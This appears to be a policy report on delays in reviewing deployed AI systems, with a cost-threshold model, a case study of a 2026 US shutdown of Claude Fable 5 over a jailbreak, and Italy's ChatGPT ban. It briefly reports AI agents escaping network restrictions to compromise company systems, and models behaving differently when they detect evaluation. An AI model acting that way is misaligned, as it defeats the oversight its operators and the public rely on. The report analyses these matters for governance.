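# Delay in Reviewing Deployed AI Systems Against Safety Gates: Harms, Evidence and Review Design

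## Safety gates, reviews and three kinds of delay

A safety gate is a test, threshold or legal condition that a system must meet before its maker may release it or keep it in use. Elevators, aircraft and medicines have long had safety gates, and AI systems are now getting them too. Developers test new models for dangerous abilities, regulators attach conditions to medical and driving software, and governments have begun to examine the most capable models. Much of the discussion concerns release, but this report covers what happens later, when someone has reason to doubt a system already in use and the doubt takes days, months or years to settle.

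An elevator in an apartment block illustrates the terms. The gate is the requirement that it have a valid inspection certificate to carry passengers. A tenant reports that the elevator stopped between floors. The *review* is the inspector's new examination, which ends in a decision on whether the elevator meets the gate. *Review time* runs from the first credible sign of a problem, here the tenant's report, to that decision, so it includes the days the report sat unread in the manager's inbox. The *default state* is whether the elevator runs or stands still until the decision. The manager could also choose an *interim measure*, a temporary restriction in force before the review ends, such as a limit of two passengers. *Contestability* is the ability of the people concerned, such as the owner who pays for repairs and the wheelchair user on the eighth floor, to see the inspector's reasons,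 answer them and get the decision reconsidered. The manager can make two kinds of error: a *wrongful stop*, which shuts down a safe elevator, and a *wrongful continuation*, which lets a dangerous one run.

The measured review time can differ by months depending on when the clock starts. Between May and July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own, using software tools) got past network restrictions during OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations. They compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May, but its wider significance became clear only with an audit in July. A review time measured from the audit would leave out about two months. The agents were being tested and were not on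 sale, and Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude only that organisations should record the interval between a signal and an adequate assessment of it. They also warn against treating this interval as a grade, since a long review can be inadequate and a short one excellent. They use "review debt" for the backlog that builds up when a laboratory trains or releases a new generation of models before it has properly assessed the problems of the last one.

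### Why passing the gate once does not settle the matter

Tests before release take place under conditions that the tester controls. In 2025 the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests the most capable models, held three workshops on monitoring AI systems after release and reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The same model can give different answers to the same input, so passing a test once does not guarantee passing it again. Developers also build models into larger products that include servers, filters and outside tools, and the usual benchmarks do not measure the whole product. Some models can detect that they are being evaluated, and may behave differently in ordinary use. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging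 Risks*, a press release for an annual assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is firmer, as it states that some models can tell the two settings apart and change their behaviour. Rao and colleagues still consider tests before release valuable, and call for repeated testing afterwards to complement them.

The system can also change after it has passed. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, distinguish risks that testers missed from risks that arise because somebody has improved a model already in use. A developer may ship a series of small updates without putting each one through the gate. Outside researchers may find better ways to prompt the model or connect it to new tools. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a company raises the number of requests that customers may send per hour, without changing the model. The old limit had been stalling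 users who wanted to run it as an autonomous agent. Once the limit is raised, such agents spread, and some are used in a campaign to destabilise a small country. Nobody had tested for this use because it was impractical under the old limit.

A deployed system's surroundings also change. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes data that drift away from the system's training data, users who adapt their behaviour to its answers, and uses that its developers never intended. Attackers also get better at *jailbreaks*, which are ways of prompting a model so that its safeguards fail to block a request. In another scenario by O'Brien and colleagues, a company's filters hold for six months until the leak of a rival's model lets attackers craft prompts that defeat them. A gate can only test against the jailbreaks that testers know or can devise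 at the time.

### Three kinds of delay

Once doubt has arisen, a slow review does a different sort of damage depending on the state of things in the meantime.

If the system stays on, delay prolongs any harm the system is doing. That harm may fall on its users or on people who never chose to use it, such as a pedestrian in front of a self-driving car or a person in a manipulated photograph. The developer keeps earning money and has little reason to hurry.

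If the system stays off, delay prolongs the loss of any benefits it provided. The developer then has strong reason to hurry, but the reviewer may have little, because lost benefits seldom make the news. O'Brien and colleagues note that a shutdown can break applications that other firms have built on a model, and that in certain industries people could die as a result. They contrast this with Microsoft's chatbot Tay, withdrawn after 16 hours, and Meta's science model Galactica, withdrawn after three days, before anyone had come to depend on either. They worry that companies will hesitate longer to withdraw a model on which thousands of products run.

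The remaining kind of delay comes from *regulatory uncertainty*, which means not knowing which rules will apply, when, or how compliance will be judged. It can hold up a decision even when the facts are known. The standard example is COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and Vadlamani and colleagues use it to show how an audit can stall. The news organisation ProPublica found that the tool disproportionately mislabelled Black defendants as likely to reoffend. The developer replied that the tool met a different standard of fairness, calibration, under which a given score should mean the same likelihood of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both claims can be true of the same data, and more testing could not have ended the dispute because nobody had settled which standard the tool had to meet. Regulatory uncertainty can delay even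 systems that nobody has yet accused of anything, since a developer may hold back a product until the rules are clear. The value of waiting also arises with the EU's AI Act, where legislators postponed the duties themselves.

### What a day of review costs

For the choice between on and off, a small model is enough to make the trade-off exact. Let *p* be the probability that the system is unsafe. If it is unsafe and on, it does harm worth *h* a day. If it is safe and off, people lose a net benefit worth *b* a day. A review of *T* days then has these expected costs:

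- system on: *p* · *h* · *T*
- system off: (1 − *p*) · *b* · *T*

Switching off has the lower expected loss when *p* · *h* is greater than (1 − *p*) · *b*, which rearranges to *p* > *b* / (*b* + *h*). The length of the review multiplies both sides, so it cancels. A slower review increases the expected loss from either choice but does not change which is better. The best length of a review, and the queues that lengthen it, are therefore a separate question.

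If the harm of an unsafe system is ten times the benefit of a safe one (*h* = 10, *b* = 1) and the review lasts 19 days (*T* = 19), the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%.

| Probability that the system is unsafe | Cost of 19 days on | Cost of 19 days off |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.9 | 18.8 |
| 5% | 9.5 | 18.1 |
| 9.1% | 17.3 | 17.3 |
| 20% | 38.0 | 15.2 |
| 50% | 95.0 | 9.5 |

At 5% the system should stay on, because the average cost of doing so is 9.5, compared with about 18 otherwise. Leaving it on costs nothing in nineteen cases out of twenty and 190 in the other. When that case occurs, the decision will look like a mistake, although it was right on the evidence. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore ask that any later inquiry judge how people decided and whether they responded to the warnings they had, rather than how things turned out.

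Medicine has long used the same rule. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates Pauker and Kassirer's version, in which a doctor should treat a patient when the probability of disease exceeds 1 / (1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who is ill and *H* is the net harm of treating someone who is not. If switching off is the treatment, *B* becomes the harm avoided, *h*, and *H* the benefit lost, *b*, so the formula becomes *b* / (*b* + *h*). Doctors apply the rule by intuition. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria with chemotherapy. Doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it kills and quick action matters, but they want something close to certainty before giving chemotherapy, because it does so much damage. By the same reasoning, a suspected fault in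 a car's steering software justifies switching it off at a low probability, while switching off a tool that a hospital cannot replace requires stronger evidence.

Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the formula works only if the probability and the outcomes are independent of each other; otherwise the analyst counts the same risk twice. If a regulator takes *p* to be the chance of a serious accident and then estimates *h* by averaging over that same chance, the regulator discounts the danger twice and will leave too many systems on.

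There are also options between leaving a system fully on and shutting it down. O'Brien and colleagues list blocking particular users, capping the number of requests, disabling features or filtering answers, and forbidding high-stakes uses. Suppose that a filter removes four fifths of the harm and a tenth of the benefit. At *p* = 5%, 19 days under the filter leave 1.9 in remaining harm and 1.8 in lost benefit. The total of 3.7 is far lower than for either leaving the system fully on or shutting it down. The figures are invented and the result depends on whether the filter works, but the example shows why so much of the argument in real cases is about interim measures.

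The model leaves out a good deal, and each omission can reverse its advice.

This calculation treats harm as a daily flow that stops when the system stops, yet some harm is irreversible. For example, once a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are published, nobody can recall the copies. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), which analyses when developers should release powerful models, adds a one-time loss for such harm. If an unsafe system left on would also cause a one-time loss *L*, the expected harm of leaving it on rises to *p* · (*h* · *T* + *L*). In the 5% example, the two options are equal when *L* is 171, or about 17 days of ordinary harm, and a larger *L* favours switching off. The length of the review also no longer cancels out, because a shorter review reduces the benefit lost by a stop but doesn't change *L*. A short precautionary stop is therefore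 easier to justify than a long one.

The model also treats all losses as falling on one party. A company that felt the whole of the lost benefit but only a tenth of the harm would put *h* at 1 and keep the system on until the probability of danger reached 50%. A regulator who was blamed for accidents but not for lost benefits would switch the system off at too low a probability. Both could choose the wrong default state even if they were careful and honest.

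If most users can move to a comparable product during the withdrawal, *b* shrinks. With *b* at 0.4, the threshold drops to 3.8%, and at *p* = 5% switching off now has the lower expected loss, 7.2 against 9.5 for leaving the system on. Would-be abusers can find substitutes too, and Commey shows that withholding a model puts defenders at a relative disadvantage whenever sophisticated adversaries obtain equivalents faster than defenders do. Commey's model assumes, without measured data, baseline averages of about 1.05 years for adversaries to find an adequate substitute and 1.43 years for defenders. At those rates, only about 5% of adversaries would have a substitute within 19 days, but 61% would have one within a year, compared with half of defenders. The objection that abusers can go elsewhere is therefore much stronger against a long withdrawal than a short one. It is weak where the worry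 is casual misuse, because opportunists seldom have an alternative.

Applying any of this requires an estimate of *b* or *h*, and the best evidence tends to come from places where a system went off, or a rule changed, for some people and not for others. For example, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in the spring of 2023, and *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared software developers in Italy with those in Austria and France before and after the block. It used difference-in-differences, which *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) calls arguably the most popular method of its kind. The method takes the change over time in a group that an event affected and subtracts the change over the same period in a group that it did not affect. If output falls from 100 to 80 in the country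 with the block and from 100 to 95 in a neighbouring country, the estimated effect of the block is a fall of 15, since output would presumably have fallen by 5 anyway. *Guide to recent advances in difference-in-differences methodology for population health studies* (Sutton, Francetic and colleagues, 2026) explains that this relies on the parallel-trends assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the event, which becomes harder to believe the longer the study runs.

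## Claude Fable 5: a deployed model withdrawn for 19 days

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5, a model it had released three days earlier. Users lost access on the evening of 12 June and regained it on 1 July, which is the 19-day period used in the worked example above. The model stayed offline during the review. Anthropic has since published many details of the review, which help in judging how much of it required a shutdown.

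### Release, shutdown and return

Fable 5 and its sibling Mythos 5 share one underlying model. In April 2026, Anthropic had released an earlier Mythos to 12 launch partners, and later to others, in a programme called Project Glasswing. That model could find unknown software flaws and combine them into working attacks. Anthropic thought this too dangerous for the general public and wanted defenders to patch their software first. Mythos 5 likewise went only to vetted Glasswing partners, while Fable 5 went to the public. Uren (2026) explains in *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence* that Fable 5's filters passed requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The filters included *safety classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. The plan to release Fable 5 publicly depended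 on filters that outsiders could not easily get around.

Both models came out on Tuesday 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 and found a jailbreak that led it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told White House officials and, afterwards, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Accounts differ on how this came about. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites two people familiar with Amazon who said that Jassy raised it on a call about something else. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person who said that Amazon was answering a request from the administration for feedback.

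Senior officials met on Friday morning. The government called Anthropic at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined three calls with about half a dozen senior officials that day. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

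Lutnick's letter barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to the models without a licence, wherever they were, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. It did not order a general shutdown, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic's other models stayed available. Lutnick seems to have wanted the models offline for everyone. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Amodei called back that night, having realised that the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

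The models came back in two stages. In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations on an attached list and for Anthropic's foreign employees. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the number of these companies and federal agencies at over 100. Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

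The controls therefore lasted 18 days. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's commentary, gives the same figure. Users went without Fable 5 for 19 days, and the listed Mythos partners went without access for about 14. The review also took 19 days if counted from Jassy's warning on 11 June to the decision on 30 June, and slightly longer if counted from when Amazon first told Anthropic.

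### The government's case and Anthropic's

The government's worry followed from Anthropic's own warnings. If Mythos was too dangerous for the public, and only filters separated Fable 5 from Mythos, anyone who got past the filters could use Mythos. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, said publicly that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. Unnamed officials said in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened Mythos's full cyber abilities. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the National Security Agency (NSA) had looked at Amazon's findings and that the administration felt it had "proof".

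Officials had also been concerned about foreign access since before Fable 5. Herrera and Nolan, citing the *Washington Post*, report that the government approved 111 organisations for Mythos and that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. In *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) reports that, according to a person familiar with the matter, the controls came partly from suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. This is the only publicly known ground that would explain why the letter covered Mythos 5, because that model's users were vetted and already had most of what a jailbreak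 of Fable 5 might unlock.

Accounts differ on whether Anthropic refused to act. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and acted "reluctantly" after he refused. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) cites officials who said Amodei asked for more time and information and made no commitment to withdraw the model. A source close to the company told Fox Business that it never refused to fix anything and had received no details of the problem in the first call.

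Anthropic responded the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It said the vulnerabilities in the demonstration were few, minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It also said that before release the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and nobody had found a *universal jailbreak*, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities at once. The company conceded that people would always find narrower jailbreaks and would probably find a universal one eventually. It aimed to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive, and to keep customer data for 30 days to catch attackers. It argued that withdrawing a model over a narrow jailbreak would, if applied to everyone, "essentially halt all new model deployments for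 all frontier model providers".

Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who runs Luta Security, agreed after Anthropic showed her Amazon's report. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents, and that the model had only done work that defenders need.

These claims differ a good deal in how well anyone can check them.

| Claim | Who makes it | How firm it is |
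|---|---|---|
| The letter required a licence worldwide and gave no reasons | Bloomberg, from a copy of the letter | Documented |
| Weaker public models could produce the same results | Anthropic, which names the models; signatories of an open letter | On the record and open to repetition, though the published tests are the company's own |
| Nobody had found a universal jailbreak | Anthropic | On the record; unnamed officials describe a much broader bypass |
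| Amodei refused to fix or withdraw the model | Sacks, by name | Disputed, and unnamed officials give a milder version |
| The NSA's check supported Amazon's findings | An unnamed White House official | No published result |
| A China-linked group had access to Mythos | One unnamed person | Anthropic says officials never raised it in talks about the controls |
| Anthropic had 90 minutes' warning and no details | Unnamed sources on the company's side | An unnamed official describes hours of talks early on Friday |
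| The government knew the release date and did not object | A source close to Anthropic | An official told Axios that the administration had asked for a delay |

Anthropic was preparing a stock market listing and was valued at $965 billion, so it had a large commercial interest in its account. But it put its claims in writing and named the models, so any competent laboratory could have tested them. The government's technical case reached the public through an adviser's posts and anonymous briefings. That may be unavoidable where intelligence is involved, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge whether officials had found something worse than what Amazon reported.

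### The "is informed" letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually does this by publishing a rule that applies to every exporter of a listed item. It can act faster with an "is informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect at once, without a draft rule or public comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, but aiming one at every foreign national in the world was unprecedented.

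Lutnick's letter rested on two provisions, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. One allows a licence requirement where an item might end up with the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. To reach people inside the United States, the letter relied on the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as sending it to that person's home country. On this reading, giving a French engineer in San Francisco access to Fable 5 would count as an export to France, unless the engineer had permanent residence.

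The procedure gave Anthropic very little to respond to. According to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times, Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The letter described how to apply for a licence, threatened criminal and civil penalties, and set no end date. Anthropic said that evening that it had received only verbal evidence of a potential jailbreak, and that it had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis of the order.

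Other departments did not have to agree either. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that the Anthropic letter had not gone through an interagency review and that the law required none, as S&P Global (2026) reported. By contrast, the State, Defense and Energy departments review a company's application for an export licence, so the application gets more scrutiny than the order that makes it necessary.

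The courts offer limited help. Companies normally contest a federal agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act. In *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State*, the appeals court for the western states held that Congress had barred such challenges to Commerce Department actions under the Export Control Reform Act, making those actions in effect unreviewable. Moloney (2025) finds similar problems with BIS's list of restricted foreign companies, where listings often lack transparency, involve prolonged delays and receive limited judicial review.

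One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued anyway. It is an American company with employees in Canada, and it had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington, DC, which the western court's rulings do not bind, to strike down the order. It argued, among other grounds, that the department had exceeded its statutory powers. The controls ended a week later, which left the judge with little to stop. A 19-day shutdown can easily end before a court considers whether it was lawful.

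### Is using a model an export?

Scholars disagree on whether the department had the power it used, though by less than their verdicts suggest. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the framework "facially plausible" and then examines what it could cover. A model's weights are clearly technology, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when customers use the model, so controlling them would affect only the company's foreign employees. Some of the model's answers might also count, since the regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, and software for cyberattacks can be such an item. That argument supports a ban on dangerous answers, but it supports a ban on all foreign use only if the filters fail to block them, and whether they do is the fact in dispute. Rozenshtein also doubts that remote use of a model is an export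 at all, and notes that the House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the law to remote access.

A Harvard Law Review blog essay, *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, develops that last doubt. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology. Fable's users see only its answers, never its weights or source code, and BIS said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. The department could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model through distillation, which means training their own system on its answers to a vast number of questions. The essay responds that an engineer can likewise laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the compiled version, yet the regulations do not treat handing over the compiled version as a deemed export. It calls the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain".

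Mayer Brown's lawyers cite three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS said that remote access to cloud software is not an export. They accept that the models' reported offensive abilities give some factual basis for finding a risk from foreign military intelligence, but they find no precedent for turning that risk into a requirement that covers every foreign person in every country. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The R Street Institute objects on policy grounds, calling the order exactly the compulsory pre-approval that a presidential order on AI had ruled out earlier in June.

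All of them would probably agree that a statute written for frontier models would work better. Anthropic has also asked for one, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### How the review spent its time

Axios described the weeks that followed as a "multi-agency crash course in AI safety". Officials and Anthropic staff held virtual meetings every day. Anthropic's senior technical staff had reached Washington by Sunday 14 June and met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday. Herrera and Nolan report that those talks had ended by Tuesday with the controls still in place. According to press accounts, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts say no developer can currently build.

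This looks like a clear case of regulatory uncertainty. Nobody had settled how resistant to jailbreaks a model needed to be, and the industry had no agreed way to grade a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic and several partners have since begun drafting a shared method.

The technical work was easier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company went through Amazon's report with Amazon and the government and tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

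Anthropic nevertheless trained a new safety classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. CAISI, the Commerce Department's own testing centre, tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agree that both sets are "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view is fair, it is the best evidence that the shutdown was a wrongful stop, because it covers the safeguards that Fable 5 had on the day it went offline. At the July hearing, Kessler identified CAISI as the part of the department that assesses models, and said that the letter rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. The department has not published that evaluation.

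The fix, a new classifier, flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic had already set its classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, to leave a margin for error, and had made that margin much wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. When attackers are rare, most of the requests a classifier blocks tend to be harmless. In an invented example where 100 of every million coding requests come from attackers, a classifier that catches 99 of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would block 9,999 harmless requests, about 99% of everything it blocked. Flagged requests go to Opus 4.8, which is better for users than a refusal, but those who chose Fable 5 for its ability get a weaker answer. Anthropic promised to reduce the false alarms over the following weeks.

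Anthropic and the government spent the rest of the time agreeing on terms. According to DW, Lutnick said on 30 June that Anthropic had committed to look for security risks and address them proactively, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. When the controls ended, Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Other developers therefore could not tell what the government would require in a future case.

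### What could have come before the shutdown

Comparing Fable 5 with weaker models was the quickest step and the most relevant to the decision. If attackers can get the same help from a model that stays on sale, withdrawing Fable 5 prevents almost no harm unless the bypass enables more than the report showed. Anthropic said on 12 June that it had already made this comparison with some models. Government testers could have repeated it over a weekend and spent the remaining time testing whether the bypass enabled more.

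The first letter could also have included much of the relief granted on 26 June. The government had already approved a list of organisations for Mythos, and officials could have removed any they distrusted. The exemption for Anthropic's foreign employees was more urgent because, as Rozenshtein pointed out, a control of this kind might shut out some of the researchers needed to repair the fault.

A tighter filter would have been a natural interim measure. Training the new classifier took part of the two weeks, but Anthropic could probably have widened the existing filter's margin sooner and accepted many false alarms for a few days. It is uncertain whether that would have stopped the technique. The officials reply that they first tried a gentler step, asking for a voluntary withdrawal, and that they could not leave what they believed was a weapon in public hands while engineers experimented.

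That reply is a good argument for a short stop, because successful cyberattacks are hard to undo. In the earlier example with a 5% chance of danger, a one-time loss of 27 is enough to justify a three-day stop, compared with 171 for a 19-day stop. So an official with a credible report and little time could reasonably have taken Fable 5 offline on Friday, but would still have owed Anthropic a written account of the problem and a test that the model could pass on Monday.

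Anthropic could also have shortened the episode. Uren, who also criticises the government for running national security policy through a chief executive's phone calls, thinks the company should have agreed to reassess its safeguards when officials asked. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a fix or a pause would have prevented the episode. If Anthropic had chosen to pause the model itself, it could also have chosen when to end the pause. The argument is weaker if the company's sources are right about the 90 minutes, since few firms would withdraw a product used by hundreds of millions of people because of a warning without details.

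### The open letter and the questions from Congress

Security professionals were the first large group to object. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, organised an open letter asking the administration to reverse the order. It had over 30 signatories on Monday 15 June (Defense One, *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model*) and more than 125 the next morning (Nusca, 2026, *U.S. cybersecurity leaders to White House*). Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) counted nearly 150. Signatories included the cryptographer Bruce Schneier and Vinh Nguyen, a former AI officer at the NSA.

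The signatories wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders", unsettled the market and put America's lead in AI at risk, with no real danger to justify it. Security teams use such models to find and repair flaws in new code and in decades of old code, and attackers do not stop while those teams are without them. The signatories said Chinese models were only months behind American ones, and that other models, including Kimi, could replicate the behaviour that had alarmed officials. They asked that future rules be made with industry and academia through a democratic process, that enforcement be transparent and leave time to repair a fault, and that restrictions be no wider than public safety requires.

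The letter contains no estimate of flaws left unrepaired or hours lost, and the signatories work in a field that buys and builds these tools. Their argument also implies a smaller loss, because if Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could do everything in Amazon's report, defenders still had those models for that kind of work and lost only the ability to do harder tasks that required Mythos 5. The signatories' strongest case concerns the vetted partners, who lost Mythos 5 for two weeks because of a fault in a different product. Italy's ban on ChatGPT provides measured effects of a withdrawal.

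Other harms concerned trust. Legion LegalTech claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm in its complaint, quoted in The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called the episode a warning about relying too heavily on certain models, according to Shivaram's *Anthropic incident leaves confusion about Trump administration's AI regulation*. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes American policy as still volatile after the controls ended, and argues that this volatility undermines safety and governance worldwide.

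On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions about the decision (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They asked for the technical evaluations behind it and the names of those who had prepared them. They also asked whether other models had the same ability and whether the department had tested them against the same standard. They wanted to know when officials first raised the problem with Anthropic, whether they gave the company the facts and a chance to fix the fault, and how long they waited before sending the letter. They also asked what criteria would end the controls, on what timetable, and who would decide. The members requested answers by 26 June, the day Lutnick let Mythos 5 partly return.

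At the July hearing Kessler denied that the letter "was based on a phone call". Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that major policy is now made through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply equally to all. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should look harder at the bureau's policies before funding more enforcement. Kessler said he expected more rules on the release of frontier models, but told Self he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He added that companies that stay outside the voluntary process now know the bureau has tools to limit the spread of their models.

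## ChatGPT in Italy, and what users lose when a system is withdrawn

The security professionals who protested against the loss of Fable 5 gave no figures for how it affected them. Economists have measured the effect on programmers' output when Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, blocked ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023. A Harvard researcher has now done the same for the 19 days without Fable 5.

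### The order and its conditions

The Garante (2024) opened its inquiry on its own initiative, after press reports that a technical fault in ChatGPT on 20 March 2023 had caused a data breach. On 30 March it issued an emergency order temporarily barring OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. ChatGPT cannot answer people without processing what they type, so OpenAI made it unavailable in Italy.

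The Garante objected to more than the fault. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data, and the Garante saw none for the mass collection of data to train ChatGPT. It also objected to the lack of a clear privacy notice and of any effective check on users' ages.

On 11 April the Garante suspended the ban and set conditions. According to the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court that later heard OpenAI's case, these included a campaign in all the main Italian media, by 15 May, to explain how ChatGPT uses personal data. Assodigitale's *Tribunale Roma blocca maxi sanzione Garante Privacy contro OpenAI* also lists fuller notices and protections for minors among the conditions. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* reports that OpenAI also made its privacy policy easier to find and gave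 EU citizens a form to refuse the use of their data in training. Italians regained access on 28 April.

By the twelfth day of the suspension, the Garante had given OpenAI a list of required measures. In this respect it did better than the US Commerce Department, whose first letter on Fable 5 set no end date and no test to pass. But the measures OpenAI could take in a few weeks were mostly notices, forms and age checks. They did not settle whether OpenAI had ever had a legal basis for training on Italians' data.

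### A legal question that outlasted the ban

| Date | Event | Days since the ban |
|---|---|---|
| 30 March 2023 | The Garante bans the processing of data from Italy | 0 |
| 11 April 2023 | The Garante suspends the ban, with conditions | 12 |
| 28 April 2023 | ChatGPT returns | 29 |
| 26 January 2024 | The Garante opens formal proceedings | 302 |
| 15 February 2024 | Ireland's authority recognises OpenAI's Irish subsidiary | 322 |
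| 2 November 2024 | The Garante decides to fine OpenAI €15 million | 583 |
| 18 March 2026 | A court in Rome annuls the fine | 1,084 |

The Garante announced the fine on 20 December 2024. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) describes it as the first GDPR fine over generative AI. The Garante found that OpenAI had failed to report the March 2023 breach to it, had trained its models without first identifying a legal basis, had informed users poorly and had no system for checking ages. It also found that OpenAI had never run the media campaign that was a condition of ChatGPT's return, and it ordered a new one lasting six months. OpenAI had missed a deadline in May 2023 and faced a penalty for it about a year and a half later, while ChatGPT stayed available throughout.

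OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and went to court. In March 2025 the court suspended payment, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. A year later the court annulled the decision imposing the fine, without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law.

The case depended on which country's authority had the power to decide it. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with its main or only European office in one member state answers to that state's authority for cross-border data processing. A company with no such office can face every national authority separately, and OpenAI had none when it launched ChatGPT. This changed in February 2024, when Ireland recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary. The Garante sent Ireland its files on continuing infringements but kept those on infringements it regarded as complete before that date.

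The Tribunale di Roma found no legal basis for this division. It relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. The court read the opinion to mean that any pending case moves to the lead authority unless the first authority has already made a final decision. The judge added that sorting infringements into finished and continuing ones would require a ruling on the substance before it was settled which authority could make that ruling. Other national authorities had already handed their files on OpenAI to Ireland.

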